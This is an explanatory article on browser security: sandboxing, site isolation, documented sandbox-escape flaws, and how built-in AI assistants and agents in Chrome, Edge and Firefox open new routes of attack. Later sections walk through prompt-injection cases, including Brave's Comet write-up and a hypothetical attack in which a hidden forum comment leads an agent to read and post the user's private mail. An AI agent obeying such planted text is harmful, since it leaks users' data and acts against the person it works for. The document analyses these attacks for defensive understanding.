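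Phones have less memory, so Chrome for Android isolates only some sites. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* says these include sites that people tend to log in to and sites where this user has entered a password. The rest can share an unlocked renderer. The browser process stops an unlocked renderer from requesting an isolated site's data, which Chromium's developers call a "citadel" check. Ana's bank would probably have its own process on her phone, while a news site she reads without an account might share one with the forum.

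Android devices with less than about 2 GB of memory get no site isolation, and neither does Chrome on iPhones, where it uses Apple's WebKit engine.

### Fission in Firefox

Mozilla calls its version Fission. In April 2021, Firefox still ran ordinary pages in a fixed set of eight content processes, so a bank's site and an attacker's site in unrelated tabs could share a process. Mozilla was testing Fission by that spring and rolled it out to desktop users in late 2021, starting with Firefox 94.

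Firefox's Fission gives each site its own process, including sites loaded in frames. Mozilla defines a site much as Chromium does, and both browsers put the `http` and `https` versions of a site in different processes. Firefox also uses a public list of domains, such as `github.io`, under which unrelated people can have their own addresses, and treats each address as a separate site.

The two projects differ in the protection they claim against a compromised process that sends false information. Gakhokidze presents Fission mainly as a way to separate memory, and so as a defence against attacks like Spectre. Chromium's developers go through cookies, passwords and permissions one by one in their threat model, but she does not. This makes it harder to judge how much another site's data would be at risk if a compromised content process requested it from Firefox's parent process. Firefox does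 have an additional layer, RLBox, which confines some third-party libraries inside the process that uses them.

### What a compromised renderer can still do

Chromium's threat model lists what a compromised renderer should not be able to do. The project's developers treat newly discovered holes in these protections as security bugs. The table applies the model to the forum's renderer in desktop Chrome.

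| What the attacker tries | Possible by design? |
|---|---|
| Read or alter the forum page Ana has open | Yes |
| Read another site's pages, stored data or saved passwords | No |
| Read another site's cookies | No |
| Open local files or the browser's settings pages | No |
| Turn on the microphone without Ana's consent | No |
| Forge a click on the address bar | No |
| Read another site's images, scripts and some other file types | Yes, unless that site opts out |
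| Forge clicks to open any number of pop-up windows | Yes |
| Send another site a request that carries its SameSite cookies | Yes |

SameSite is a cookie attribute that sites use to defend against cross-site request forgery. Chromium's developers list its protection against compromised renderers as work in progress, so an attacker who controls a renderer could still forge requests to a site that relies on SameSite alone.

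If the forum marks its session cookie "HttpOnly", which hides a cookie from scripts, the browser never sends it to the renderer. The attacker can then act as Ana on the forum while the renderer is running, but cannot copy the cookie and log in from elsewhere.

### The end of attack A

The attacker's code is running in the forum's renderer in up-to-date desktop Chrome. It has failed to open the tax return, so the attacker next targets the bank.

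Ana's bank tab runs in a different process, so the bank's page is not in the compromised renderer's memory. The attacker loads the bank in an invisible frame, but Chrome puts the frame in a separate renderer locked to the bank. If the bank has told browsers not to show its pages in frames, as many do, Chrome does not load the page in the frame. The attacker then requests the account page as though it were an image, but the filter recognises the response as HTML and discards it. A forged request for the bank's cookies also fails, and Chrome may respond by terminating the compromised renderer, which Ana would see as a crashed tab.

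The attacker can still try to trigger a payment at the bank through cross-site request forgery, without seeing the reply. Banks can guard against this by putting a secret value in their payment page and rejecting any payment that arrives without it. The filter stops the attacker from reading that page and obtaining the value.

Without a second exploit, attack A therefore gives the attacker Ana's forum account and perhaps some pictures from other sites. The attacker does not get the tax return, her saved passwords, her mail or her bank balance, and leaves no program on her computer. The result in Firefox should be similar, though it is less certain that forged requests for another site's data would fail.

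A sandbox escape into the browser process defeats both barriers, because that process has the same rights to Ana's files as she does and handles the data of every site she uses.

### An escape used for espionage

In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky detected attackers using such an escape. They sent personalised emails inviting people at Russian media outlets, universities, government bodies and banks to a real academic forum, the Primakov Readings. Anyone who opened the link in Chrome or another Chromium-based browser was infected without doing anything else. The attackers installed spyware that recorded keystrokes and, by default, searched for documents, including PDF files such as Ana's `tax-2025.pdf`.

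Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* traces the escape, CVE-2025-2783, to a quirk of Windows handles. (CVE numbers identify publicly recorded security flaws.) A browser process often passes a renderer a handle to an open object. Some Windows functions return a *pseudo handle* instead of an ordinary handle. A pseudo handle is a fixed number that means "the current process" or "the current thread" (a thread is one sequence of instructions that a process is running), so what it refers to depends on which process uses it.

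Chrome's code for passing handles checked for the special number that means "the current process" but not for the one that means "the current thread". When a compromised renderer sent the thread number, the browser process interpreted it as its own thread and gave the renderer a real handle to that thread. The attackers could then run their code in the browser process without corrupting its memory or breaking a Windows rule. The renderer's restricted token worked as designed and would have kept the renderer from opening the thread itself, but the browser process had more rights and gave it the handle.

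Google fixed the flaw in Chrome 134. Firefox's developers then found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-2857, in their own code. According to Mozilla (2025), a compromised child process could make the parent process return an "unintentionally powerful handle". The Firefox flaw affected only Windows, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 136.0.4, released on 27 March 2025.

Kaspersky never obtained the exploit that the attackers must have used first, to take control of the renderer.

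### The flaws of 2026

Attackers can still take that first step. From the start of 2026 to 10 November, Google patched eight Chrome flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026). The eighth was a use-after-free bug in the code that handles XML. The seventh, in Chrome's JavaScript engine, let a web page run an attacker's code only "inside the sandbox", according to Google's description in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Help Net Security, 2026). Google did not say whether the attackers had combined it with a sandbox escape.

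Browser makers found many of the year's escapes themselves, using AI models. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a search of Chrome's code with the company's Gemini model. The search found a flaw that let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files. For the more than 13 years that the flaw was in the code, an attacker who knew of it might have reached Ana's tax return even with every Windows restriction on the renderer in force. SecurityWeek identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-3545, which Google fixed in Chrome 145.

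The team then fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Most such bugs don't let an attacker escape the sandbox, and the total reflects both a more thorough search of old code and the code's quality.

Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in Firefox 150 that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview identified, and rated 180 of them high severity. To search for sandbox escapes, Mozilla's engineers let the model rewrite the parts of Firefox that run in the content process, simulating an attacker who already controls that process. The model then had to find a way into the unmodified parent process.

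Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes twelve bugs that AI models helped to find, including several sandbox escapes. One resembles the first step of attack A. A compromised content process could send the parent process any image as desktop wallpaper, and the parent process would decode it. An attacker with a suitable bug in an image decoder could have exploited that bug a second time, in a process without a sandbox. In other cases, the parent process mishandled the timing of messages or treated a number in a message as a reference to an object.

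Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering *prototypes* in the parent process. Prototypes are the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had stopped repairing these escapes one at a time and made prototypes unchangeable by default. Its engineers later found in the model's logs that it had tried this route many times and been blocked each time.

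Mozilla generally does not build working exploits to test its bugs. It assumes that any memory error of certain types might be exploitable, so 180 high-severity bugs may include some that no attacker could use. An attacker also usually needs to combine several bugs to break into Ana's computer.

AI models have also become better at combining exploits. Early in 2026, Claude found 22 flaws in Firefox and wrote an exploit for one of them. Anthropic's researchers called the exploit "crude", and it worked only in a test version of the browser without the sandbox. The team said Claude was not yet writing full chains, which are sets of exploits that together let an attacker get from a web page out of the sandbox, SC Media reported. By October, researchers at the security company XBOW had used an OpenAI model to build a full chain for Chrome in six days, according to *Google pays record $250,000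 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026).

The browser's AI features add code that has had the same conventional kinds of flaw, which attackers can exploit without misleading a model. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-17991* (2026) records a failure to check input in Chrome's "AI" component that could potentially let a compromised renderer escape the sandbox. Google rated it low severity and fixed it in Chrome 151, and Edge needed an update too. Vulners' *CVE-2026-5874* lists an earlier use-after-free bug in a component called PrivateAI, which could also have allowed an escape if an attacker persuaded the user to make particular gestures.

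### Getting the repair to Ana

A fix protects Ana only once her browser is running it. Chromium's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix and work out the flaw before users receive the update. Google's security team estimates that it takes one or two days to assess a flaw and then write, test and release a fix, and warns that users may take much longer to restart the browser. Google is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to replace renderers and other helper processes while Chrome is running.

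Some repairs take much longer. In late August 2026, Google found a critical sandbox escape in Variations, the component that switches experimental features on and off, and it released the fix on 23 November. Clubic's *Google corrige une rare faille critique dans Chrome* reports no known attacks using the flaw, but notes that Google planned to roll out the update over days or weeks.

### The price of an escape

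Google pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, and the amounts roughly indicate difficulty. Under its spring 2026 rules, a full chain of exploits ending in Chrome's browser process could earn up to $250,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. Google offered up to $250,128 more if the chain defeated MiraclePtr, Chrome's protection against use-after-free bugs.

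Those rules also ended the special bonuses for running code in a renderer, because Google thought AI had made such exploits almost routine to demonstrate. They limited the full-chain bonus to four payments. Google had awarded all four by mid-October, according to OKdiario's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error*.

Google still rewards researchers for parts of a chain. Since 13 October, it has offered up to $20,000 each for a high-impact escape that does not depend on a memory bug and for a controlled write to the browser process's memory demonstrated from a web page. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) gives a maximum of $8,000 for a memory bug in a renderer. Google therefore still offers more for an escape than for the exploit that comes before it, but the four largest bonuses lasted less than six months.

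## 2025: assistants are built into Chrome, Edge and Firefox

Attack B depends on the browser's AI feature layer, which did not exist when Google's engineers designed the sandbox and site isolation. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla have each built such a layer but given their assistants different powers.

### Gemini in Chrome

Google added its assistant, Gemini, to Chrome in September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). A button at the top of the window opens a side panel, where Ana can ask about the page she is reading.

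When Ana opens the panel, Chrome shares the content of her current tab by default, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. She can stop sharing that tab or add up to 10 others. *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026) gave the same limit in November 2026. The panel also connects to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome*. If Ana's mail is in Gmail, Gemini may be able to read it even when she has no mail tab open.

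Google launched its browser agent, *auto browse*, on 28 January 2026 for US subscribers to its two most expensive AI plans, and at first it worked only on computers (Android Central, *The latest Gemini feature in Chrome lets the AI browse the internet*). It reached Android phones in the US in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*), and Google later introduced it in India. On 3 December Google extended it to a cheaper plan in both countries (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Chrome users who do not pay for one of these plans have an assistant that can read pages, but they do not have auto browse.

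Ana can tell auto browse to compare products and put one in her basket, book a hotel or make an appointment. McNeal reports that a Google vice-president used it to fill in a school lottery form more than ten pages long. Gemini first shows Ana a plan, and after she approves it, the agent works in a tab of her own browser. AI Pro subscribers can start up to 20 tasks a day, and Ultra subscribers up to 200.

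Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that the agent can use the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in. With Ana's permission, Google Password Manager can also sign the agent in to a site without revealing the password to Gemini. This prevents the agent from leaking the password, but the agent still has access to the account.

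Another Google agent, Gemini Spark, can use either Ana's own Chrome or a separate browser on a remote machine. The remote browser does not share her sessions. When a site there requires a login, the task stops until she takes over and signs in. An attacker whose injected instruction reached Spark in a fresh remote browser would therefore have far less to misuse than in her local one.

### Copilot in Edge

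Microsoft had offered a chatbot in Edge's sidebar since 2023. In July 2025 it introduced Copilot Mode, an optional, experimental mode in which its assistant, Copilot, could view all of a user's open tabs with their permission. In October it released a limited US preview of Copilot Actions, which could carry out tasks such as unsubscribing from newsletters or reserving a table. The following month it announced an agent mode for organisations that use Edge for Business.

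Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, groups Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome together as "AI browsers". In both, the browser maker supplies the assistant and builds it into the browser.

### Firefox's sidebar and its separate window

Mozilla began by connecting Firefox to other companies' assistants. In February 2025 it started offering all users an optional sidebar that displays the web site of a chatbot they choose, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Le Chat. Ana can select text on a page and send it to the chatbot with a ready-made request, such as to summarise or explain it, and the chatbot answers in the sidebar. The chatbot cannot click or type in her other tabs, so a hostile comment on the page could distort the summary but could not make the chatbot send a payment through her bank's web site.

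In November 2025 Mozilla announced a more closely integrated assistant in an optional third kind of window, alongside normal and private ones. The window was originally named AI Window and later renamed Smart Window. Firefox 148, released in February 2026, added a single switch that blocks the browser's generative AI features, including ones that Mozilla adds later.

### One request, from the panel to the click

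Suppose Ana uses Chrome with auto browse and types, "Summarise this thread and subscribe me to new replies." The request needs both an answer and an action, so it passes through the whole AI feature layer.

The panel she types in has two parts. The outer part is a Chrome page with the internal address `chrome://glic`. It uses a *webview*, a component that displays a web site inside another page, to load the same Gemini web app that Ana could open in a tab. The web app cannot call the browser process directly. It sends messages to the outer page, which forwards them through Mojo, according to Chromium's *Glic web client API implementation*. Renderers display both parts, but the browser process accepts requests from this panel that it would refuse from the forum.

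The browser process then needs the text of the thread. Chromium's *Annotated Page Content (APC)* describes how code in the renderer collects it. The code reads the page's layout tree, the renderer's record of what it has laid out for display, and builds a second tree of text, links, images, tables and form fields. Each item has a type and a position, so the agent can later find the right button. This second tree covers parts of the page Ana would have to scroll to see. It leaves out scripts, because users do not see them, and the contents of password fields unless Ana has made them visible. It includes what she has typed into other fields.

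Frames from other sites are in other renderers, so no single renderer can supply the whole page. The browser process collects a tree from each frame and joins them into one document. In Chromium's code, the browser process labels each frame with the origin in its own records, which prevents a compromised renderer from passing off its frame as part of the bank's site. The joined document nevertheless puts text from several sites side by side, after site isolation had kept it in separate processes. Chromium's developers leave it to each feature that uses the document to handle this safely. (Researchers have since measured how much the released assistants can read from frames and other tabs.)

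The browser sends the document and Ana's request to Gemini, which runs on Google's servers. The model has no direct access to her computer. It can only return text for the panel to display and requests for actions. Here it returns a summary and a request to click the "Subscribe" button.

The browser process handles the action using several objects, including one that represents the whole task, an "execution engine" that runs the task, and a "tool" for each action, such as clicking, typing or opening an address. Before using a tool, the browser process runs that tool's checks and discards the tool if they fail, according to the comments in Chromium's code. For a click, it then sends a message to the forum's renderer, where a component that Chromium (2025) calls the tool executor clicks in the page.

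The page may have changed while the model was working, for example if a new reply pushed the button further down. Chrome therefore looks for an element that matches the original in type, position and clickability, and it can also compare their text.

The forum's own script responds to the click by sending a request to the server, and the browser attaches Ana's session cookie. The forum subscribes her to the thread.

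| Step | Where it happens | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Ana types her request | Renderers that display the panel | Sandboxed, but able to request special browser functions |
| Chrome collects the thread | The forum's renderer, and others for frames from other sites | Sandboxed, each locked to one site on desktop |
| Chrome joins and labels the content | Browser process | Ana's ordinary rights on the computer |
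| Gemini writes an answer and chooses an action | Google's servers | No direct access to Ana's computer |
| Chrome checks the action and passes it on | Browser process | Ana's ordinary rights on the computer |
| Chrome clicks the button | The forum's renderer | Sandboxed, but logged in to the forum as Ana |

The table describes Chrome. Edge divides its work into processes in the same way, but Microsoft writes its own code for Copilot. Firefox's sidebar has a shorter path. The chatbot's site is ordinary web content, so a content process displays it, and Firefox passes it the text that Ana chose to send. The path ends when the chatbot company's servers produce the answer.

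### Models that run on the computer

Chrome also has a smaller model, Gemini Nano, which runs on the user's computer and does not operate the side panel's agent. Sims reports in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model* that Gemini Nano is used for writing assistance and a handful of other features, and that Chrome downloads it again if the user deletes it.

Web sites can also use the model, through functions that Chrome offers for tasks such as summarising text. The first use of one can start the download. Chrome tests the speed of the computer's graphics processor and chooses a version with about 4 billion or 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*. It can also run the model on the main processor of a suitable computer. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* notes that once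 the model is installed, any site with an `https` address can run it without asking the user. Mozilla has objected to the most general of these functions, the Prompt API, over interoperability, control and responsibility, according to ilSoftware.it's *Google Chrome installa un modello AI locale da 4 GB senza avvisare?* (2026).

Chrome runs the model in a separate process. Chromium's developers assume they can trust the model, because Google supplies it, but not necessarily the data it processes. They give the process its own type of sandbox, which they describe in the source code as equivalent to the graphics process's. This sandbox is looser than a renderer's. On Windows, for example, it has a higher integrity level.

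On some systems the process may have had no sandbox. Chromium's *process sandboxes by platform*, last updated for Chrome 128 in 2024, lists it as unsandboxed on Android and desktop Linux. A later Chromium change, *ondevice*, lets the sandboxed process read a Linux system file that shows which processors are active. That change may apply only to ChromeOS, which is also based on Linux, so it does not prove that desktop Linux now has the sandbox.

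Firefox also runs small local models, for example to translate pages and describe images in PDF files, and keeps this work out of the parent process. Microsoft has tested a local model in Edge, Phi-4-mini, that web sites can use much as they use Gemini Nano.

### Memory bugs in the code that runs a model

Attackers can attack the AI feature layer through a memory bug in the code that runs a model, a flaw in the privileged panel, or text that misleads the model. The sandbox was built to contain memory bugs and can still do so here, depending on which process has the bug.

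The software that runs a model is ordinary code that does a lot of arithmetic on large blocks of memory. If it mishandles an unusual input, an attacker might be able to take over its process, as the attacker in attack A takes over a renderer with a malformed image. Ana would not need to ask the assistant anything, because a hostile page can send text to Gemini Nano directly.

On Windows or macOS, the attacker would then be in a sandboxed process and would have to escape the sandbox to reach `tax-2025.pdf`. On desktop Linux, if the 2024 list still applies, the process would already have Ana's ordinary rights and could open the file. With the larger Gemini model, the code runs on Google's servers, so a bug of this kind would endanger them instead.

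The code around the model that handles page content can also have memory bugs. The part that collects text runs inside the page's renderer, so exploiting it would give an attacker no more access than any other renderer compromise. The part that joins the frames runs in the browser process and handles data that a compromised renderer can control, so a serious bug there could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

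### CVE-2026-0628: script inside the Gemini panel

The panel needs privileges that no web page has. Gemini can talk with Ana aloud, see her screen and work with her files, so Chrome gives the web app in the panel access to the microphone, camera, screenshots and local files. An attacker who can run a script in the panel gets the same access without exploiting a memory bug.

Gal Weizman of Unit 42 found a way to do this with a browser extension, an add-on that users install to change how the browser or its pages behave. Extensions may alter web sites if they have permission, but they are not supposed to control other extensions or the browser itself. Weizman's extension needed only a common permission, declarativeNetRequest, which lets extensions block or change web requests and responses. Ad blockers use it to block ads.

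Google deliberately lets an extension with this permission change the Gemini web app when Ana opens it in a normal tab. This does little harm because the app has no special powers there. In the panel, Chrome loads the same app from the same address but connects it to the camera, files and other functions. Chrome should have ignored extensions' rules for requests from the panel but applied them. Weizman later explained, according to The Hacker News, that Chromium's developers had forgotten to exclude webviews such as the panel's from those rules.

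The extension could therefore put its own JavaScript into the app as it loaded in the panel. Unit 42 showed Google that an ordinary extension could then:

- turn on the camera and microphone without asking the user
- reach local files and folders
- take screenshots of tabs showing any `https` site
- display a false message in the panel, which users would take for part of Chrome

The user only had to click the Gemini button. The flaw received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

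Unit 42 notes that attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions before and sent malicious updates to existing users. Suppose Ana had installed an extension that finds discount codes, and its developer then sold it to a criminal. The next time she opened Gemini, the extension's script could have accessed her Documents folder and taken a screenshot of her bank page.

The sandbox would not have protected the tax return, even with every restriction on the renderers in force. A script in the panel cannot open the file itself, but it can call the functions that Chrome provides to the panel, and Chrome carries out those requests with rights that a renderer lacks. Site isolation would not have protected the bank page either, because a screenshot captures the rendered page without the attacker having to enter the bank's renderer. Chrome treated the script's requests as Gemini's because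 they came from the panel, which made Chrome a confused deputy, as it was when attackers used the pseudo handle in 2025.

However, an attacker could not have done this with the forum comment alone. Ana had to have the malicious extension installed first, and NVD's *CVE-2026-0628 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists this as a condition of the attack. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells a browser that it advertises as protection against such extensions. But Google reproduced the attack and rated the flaw high severity.

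Google released the fix in Chrome 143 on 6 January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Google Chrome Pushes Critical Security Update for 3B Users* (2026). The faulty code was in Chromium, so Microsoft also shipped the fix in Edge, as Neowin's *Microsoft updates Edge with fixes for a high-severity security vulnerability* reported. Unit 42 demonstrated the attack on Chrome's Gemini panel, which Edge does not have.

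Accounts differ on when Google learned of the flaw. Unit 42 gives 23 October 2025, and ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* also gives October. Google's release note, copied in the forum thread *Google Chrome Stable Channel Updates*, gives 23 November, as do TechRepublic and The Hacker News. Since the day is the same, one of the original documents probably has the wrong month.

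Google's bug tracker assigns numbers that rise over time, and this flaw's number suggests that it was reported in November. The number, 463155954, falls between those of a Chrome flaw reported on 12 November (460017370, CVE-2025-13223) and another reported on 8 December (466786677). A report filed in October should have had a lower number than either. Unit 42 could have contacted Google privately before the entry existed, but 23 November is the better-supported date. Counting from then, Google took about six weeks to release a fix, compared with nearly eleven counting from Unit 42's date.

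### Text that misleads the model

Attack B doesn't require a memory bug or an extension. When Ana asks for a summary, the forum's renderer collects the hostile comment along with the other replies. Leaving scripts out of the collected content makes no difference, because the comment contains none. The browser process correctly labels the text as coming from the forum and passes it on.

If the model treats the comment as an instruction, it may return a different action from the one Ana wanted. Google warns on its help page that such text could lead the agent to post private information from a user's emails on a public site or send the emails to an outside service, and that the instructions may be invisible to the user. Google has built restrictions and confirmation requests into auto browse to make this harder. The sandbox does not help, because the agent can do all of this with capabilities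 it is allowed to use.

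## From August 2025: why a prompt injection needs no sandbox escape

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of the browser company Brave, showed how an attacker could take over a stranger's account with a Reddit comment, without exploiting a memory bug. They targeted Comet, the AI company Perplexity's browser, which has a built-in agent. In *Agentic Browser Security*, they describe a comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it.

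The user opened the Reddit post and pressed Comet's button for summarising the page. With no further action from the user, the agent read the hidden text and followed its instructions. It copied the email address from the user's Perplexity account page and started a new login with it, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. The agent then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code. It posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to log in to the user's Perplexity account.

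Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave retested it and found it incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Further tests showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped attacks of this kind, so Brave reported the problem again.

In April 2025, before releasing Comet, Perplexity had hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for such flaws by attacking the assistant. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five exploits, each of which sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user asked for a summary of a hostile page. Perplexity's security lead says the company closed those gaps before launch, though Brave still found another within a few months. Brave competes with Perplexity and was developing its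 own agent, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. Brave later disclosed several more, which *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* presents as proof that the whole industry has the problem.

### Attack B, check by check

The attacker wants a private message from Ana's mailbox. When Ana asks for a summary of the forum thread, the model treats the hostile comment as an instruction. The agent opens her mail, reads a message, returns to the forum, types the message into the reply box and clicks the button to post it. The table describes an agent that is allowed to act on any site, without the limits that browser makers have put on their own agents.

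| Check | What it inspects | What happens in attack B | Why the action goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer sandbox | A renderer's requests to the operating system | Renderers display the mail and the forum as usual | No renderer tries to open a file or start a program |
| Site isolation | Whether a renderer's request fits the site it is locked to | The mail renderer requests mail, and the forum renderer requests forum pages | Every request fits, and the browser process carries the text across |
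| Same-origin policy | Attempts by one origin's scripts to read another origin | No forum script reads the mail page | The agent reads it, and the rule covers only scripts |
| Session cookies | Which account a request belongs to | The agent's requests carry Ana's cookies | Both sites treat the requests as hers |
| Defences against forged requests | Where a request started, and whether it includes a secret value from the site's own page | The agent clicks the forum's own button | The request starts in the right place and includes the value |
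| Permission prompts | Whether a site wants something protected, such as the camera | Neither site does | Reading mail and posting a reply need no permission |

Attack B doesn't exploit a bug in the renderers, so there is no compromised renderer for the sandbox to contain. The renderers still cannot open the tax return on Ana's disk, but she has uploaded a copy to her accountant's site. If she is still logged in there, the agent can open that copy just as she can.

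Site isolation protects against a renderer that sends false information, which no renderer does in attack B. The browser process itself collects the text of the mail page and later has the forum's renderer type part of it into the reply box. Google's Parker warns that a compromised agent able to use any site is "effectively a Site Isolation bypass".

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, point out that the same-origin policy blocks automated transfers between sites by scripts but lets people copy text from one site and paste it into another. An agent's transfers are also automated, but the browser allows them as if a person had made them. The injected text then works as a kind of script for the agent.

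Even without an attacker, an agent can leak content from one site to another. If a page contains a frame from another site, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box, the outer site may receive the frame's content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They use the term *cross-origin action forgery* for attacks in which one site uses the agent to act on another, such as by submitting a form.

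Sites' defences against forged requests fail because the agent does not need to forge a request. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* describes a header called Sec-Fetch-Site, which browsers send to show whether a request came from the same origin, the same site, another site or directly from the user. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* lists it among the headers that even a compromised renderer should not control. In attack A, the secret value in the bank's payment page stopped the forged payment. An agent that follows an injected instruction can open the real payment page, where the value is already in the form. When the agent clicks the button, the header correctly shows that the request came from the bank's own page.

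Other checks depend on a person using the browser. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) gives the examples of pop-ups, which a page may open only after a user action such as a click, and the address bar, which shows people whose page they are on. When an agent controls the browser, a click is no longer evidence that a person wanted anything, and there may be nobody looking at the address bar.

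Judging the agent's clicks instead would be unreliable. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain in *ceLLMate* that the same command may open an email or delete it, depending on what is at that spot on the screen. Blocking individual addresses isn't reliable either. In their early experiments, an agent that could not go straight to a forbidden site reached it through a search engine.

Some older checks still hinder the attacker. If Ana's mail site blocks other sites from framing it, an attacker cannot embed her inbox in a hostile page and wait for her to ask for a summary. The agent has to open the mail site itself. Limits on cookies in frames have a similar effect, since the embedded page may load without her being logged in. Neither measure helps when the hostile content is in the frame, such as in an advertisement, and the private content is on the page around it.

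A permission prompt still protects the microphone as long as only Ana can answer it. If her bank has ended her session, the agent gets a login page. A one-time code on a separate phone would stop the agent there, but a code sent to a mailbox the agent can read gives little protection, as the Comet attack showed.

### The confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells the "nearly true" story of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.

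Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the file. The billing information was lost, although the access check had worked as designed.

Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. Barring the compiler from writing to the billing file would not protect the other sensitive files in the directory. Barring it from writing debugging output anywhere in the directory might block users who had legitimate access to files there. In his view, the real fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, and no way to specify which one to use for a given write.

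His remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it, even if they knew its name.

Ana's agent is in much the same position as the compiler in Hardy's story. It works for her and has the authority of all her logged-in sessions. The person who wrote the comment can't access her mail, but can mention it in text that the agent will read, much as the attacker in Hardy's story supplied only a file name.

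His remedy is harder to apply to a language model. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could have attached the right capability to each. In the agent, Ana's request and the forum comment both end up in the text the model uses to choose its next action. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current models have no internal boundary between instructions and data because they only predict the next piece of text. Databases do have this boundary, so programmers could stop SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query.

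David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what an attacker can gain from confusing it. Under one rule in the article, a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. After reading the thread, Ana's agent would have as little access to her mail as the stranger who wrote the comment. That would stop attack B, but it would also block any legitimate task that involves both the forum and her mail.

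### Trail of Bits' four zones

In January 2026 Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a general model of these attacks based on tests of several browsers with agents. It does not name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure, so readers can't be certain whether the results apply to Chrome, Edge or Firefox.

The model divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The *chat context* is the conversation and the agent's other working data on the user's side. *Third-party servers* usually run the language model. *Browsing origins* are the sites the user visits, each of which is a separate zone. The *external network* is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages. Each of the agent's tools, such as opening a page or searching the browsing history, moves data between zones. Trail of Bits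 sorts the dangerous transfers into four classes.

| Violation | Where the data goes | Example with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From an untrusted source into the chat context | The model receives the hostile comment |
| CTX_IN | From a browsing origin into the chat context | The agent reads her mail |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The agent logs her in to a site |
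| CTX_OUT | From the chat context to the external network | The agent posts her message where the attacker can see it |

Attack B combines INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. INJECTION alone lets an attacker plant false information, and the testers used it to make an assistant claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker steal the conversation, and adding CTX_IN as well lets the attacker steal data from the user's accounts. In a test that combined INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN, the agent silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information.

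CTX_OUT is difficult to prevent because almost any request can carry data. Trail of Bits sent information out through ordinary web searches. Search results can also leak information. A search for nearby restaurants returned results tailored to the user, which revealed the user's city to the agent without it opening any private account.

Trail of Bits compares these attacks with two older ones. The first is *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker's script runs as part of someone else's page. Prompt injection resembles it because in both, the attacker's data becomes an instruction. The testers sent a user a hostile Instagram message, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent leaked contact names or parts of other messages. They compare this with a malicious script stored on a site. The second is cross-site request forgery, which they compare with the theft of data from another site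 because both rely on the browser attaching the user's cookies.

The comparison is useful, but it makes the new attacks seem easier to defend against than they are. Stripping scripts from comments protects Ana's forum against cross-site scripting but not against instructions written in plain text. The same-origin policy would confine an injected script to the forum, while an injected instruction works on any site the agent can use. An attacker who forges a request normally cannot read the reply, but an agent can read it and decide what to do next.

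A prompt injection could also send the agent to a page that exploits a known memory bug in the browser. Trail of Bits found that many browsers with agents run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, so such an exploit may still work. The sandbox would then be the user's main protection again.

### Is this only phishing?

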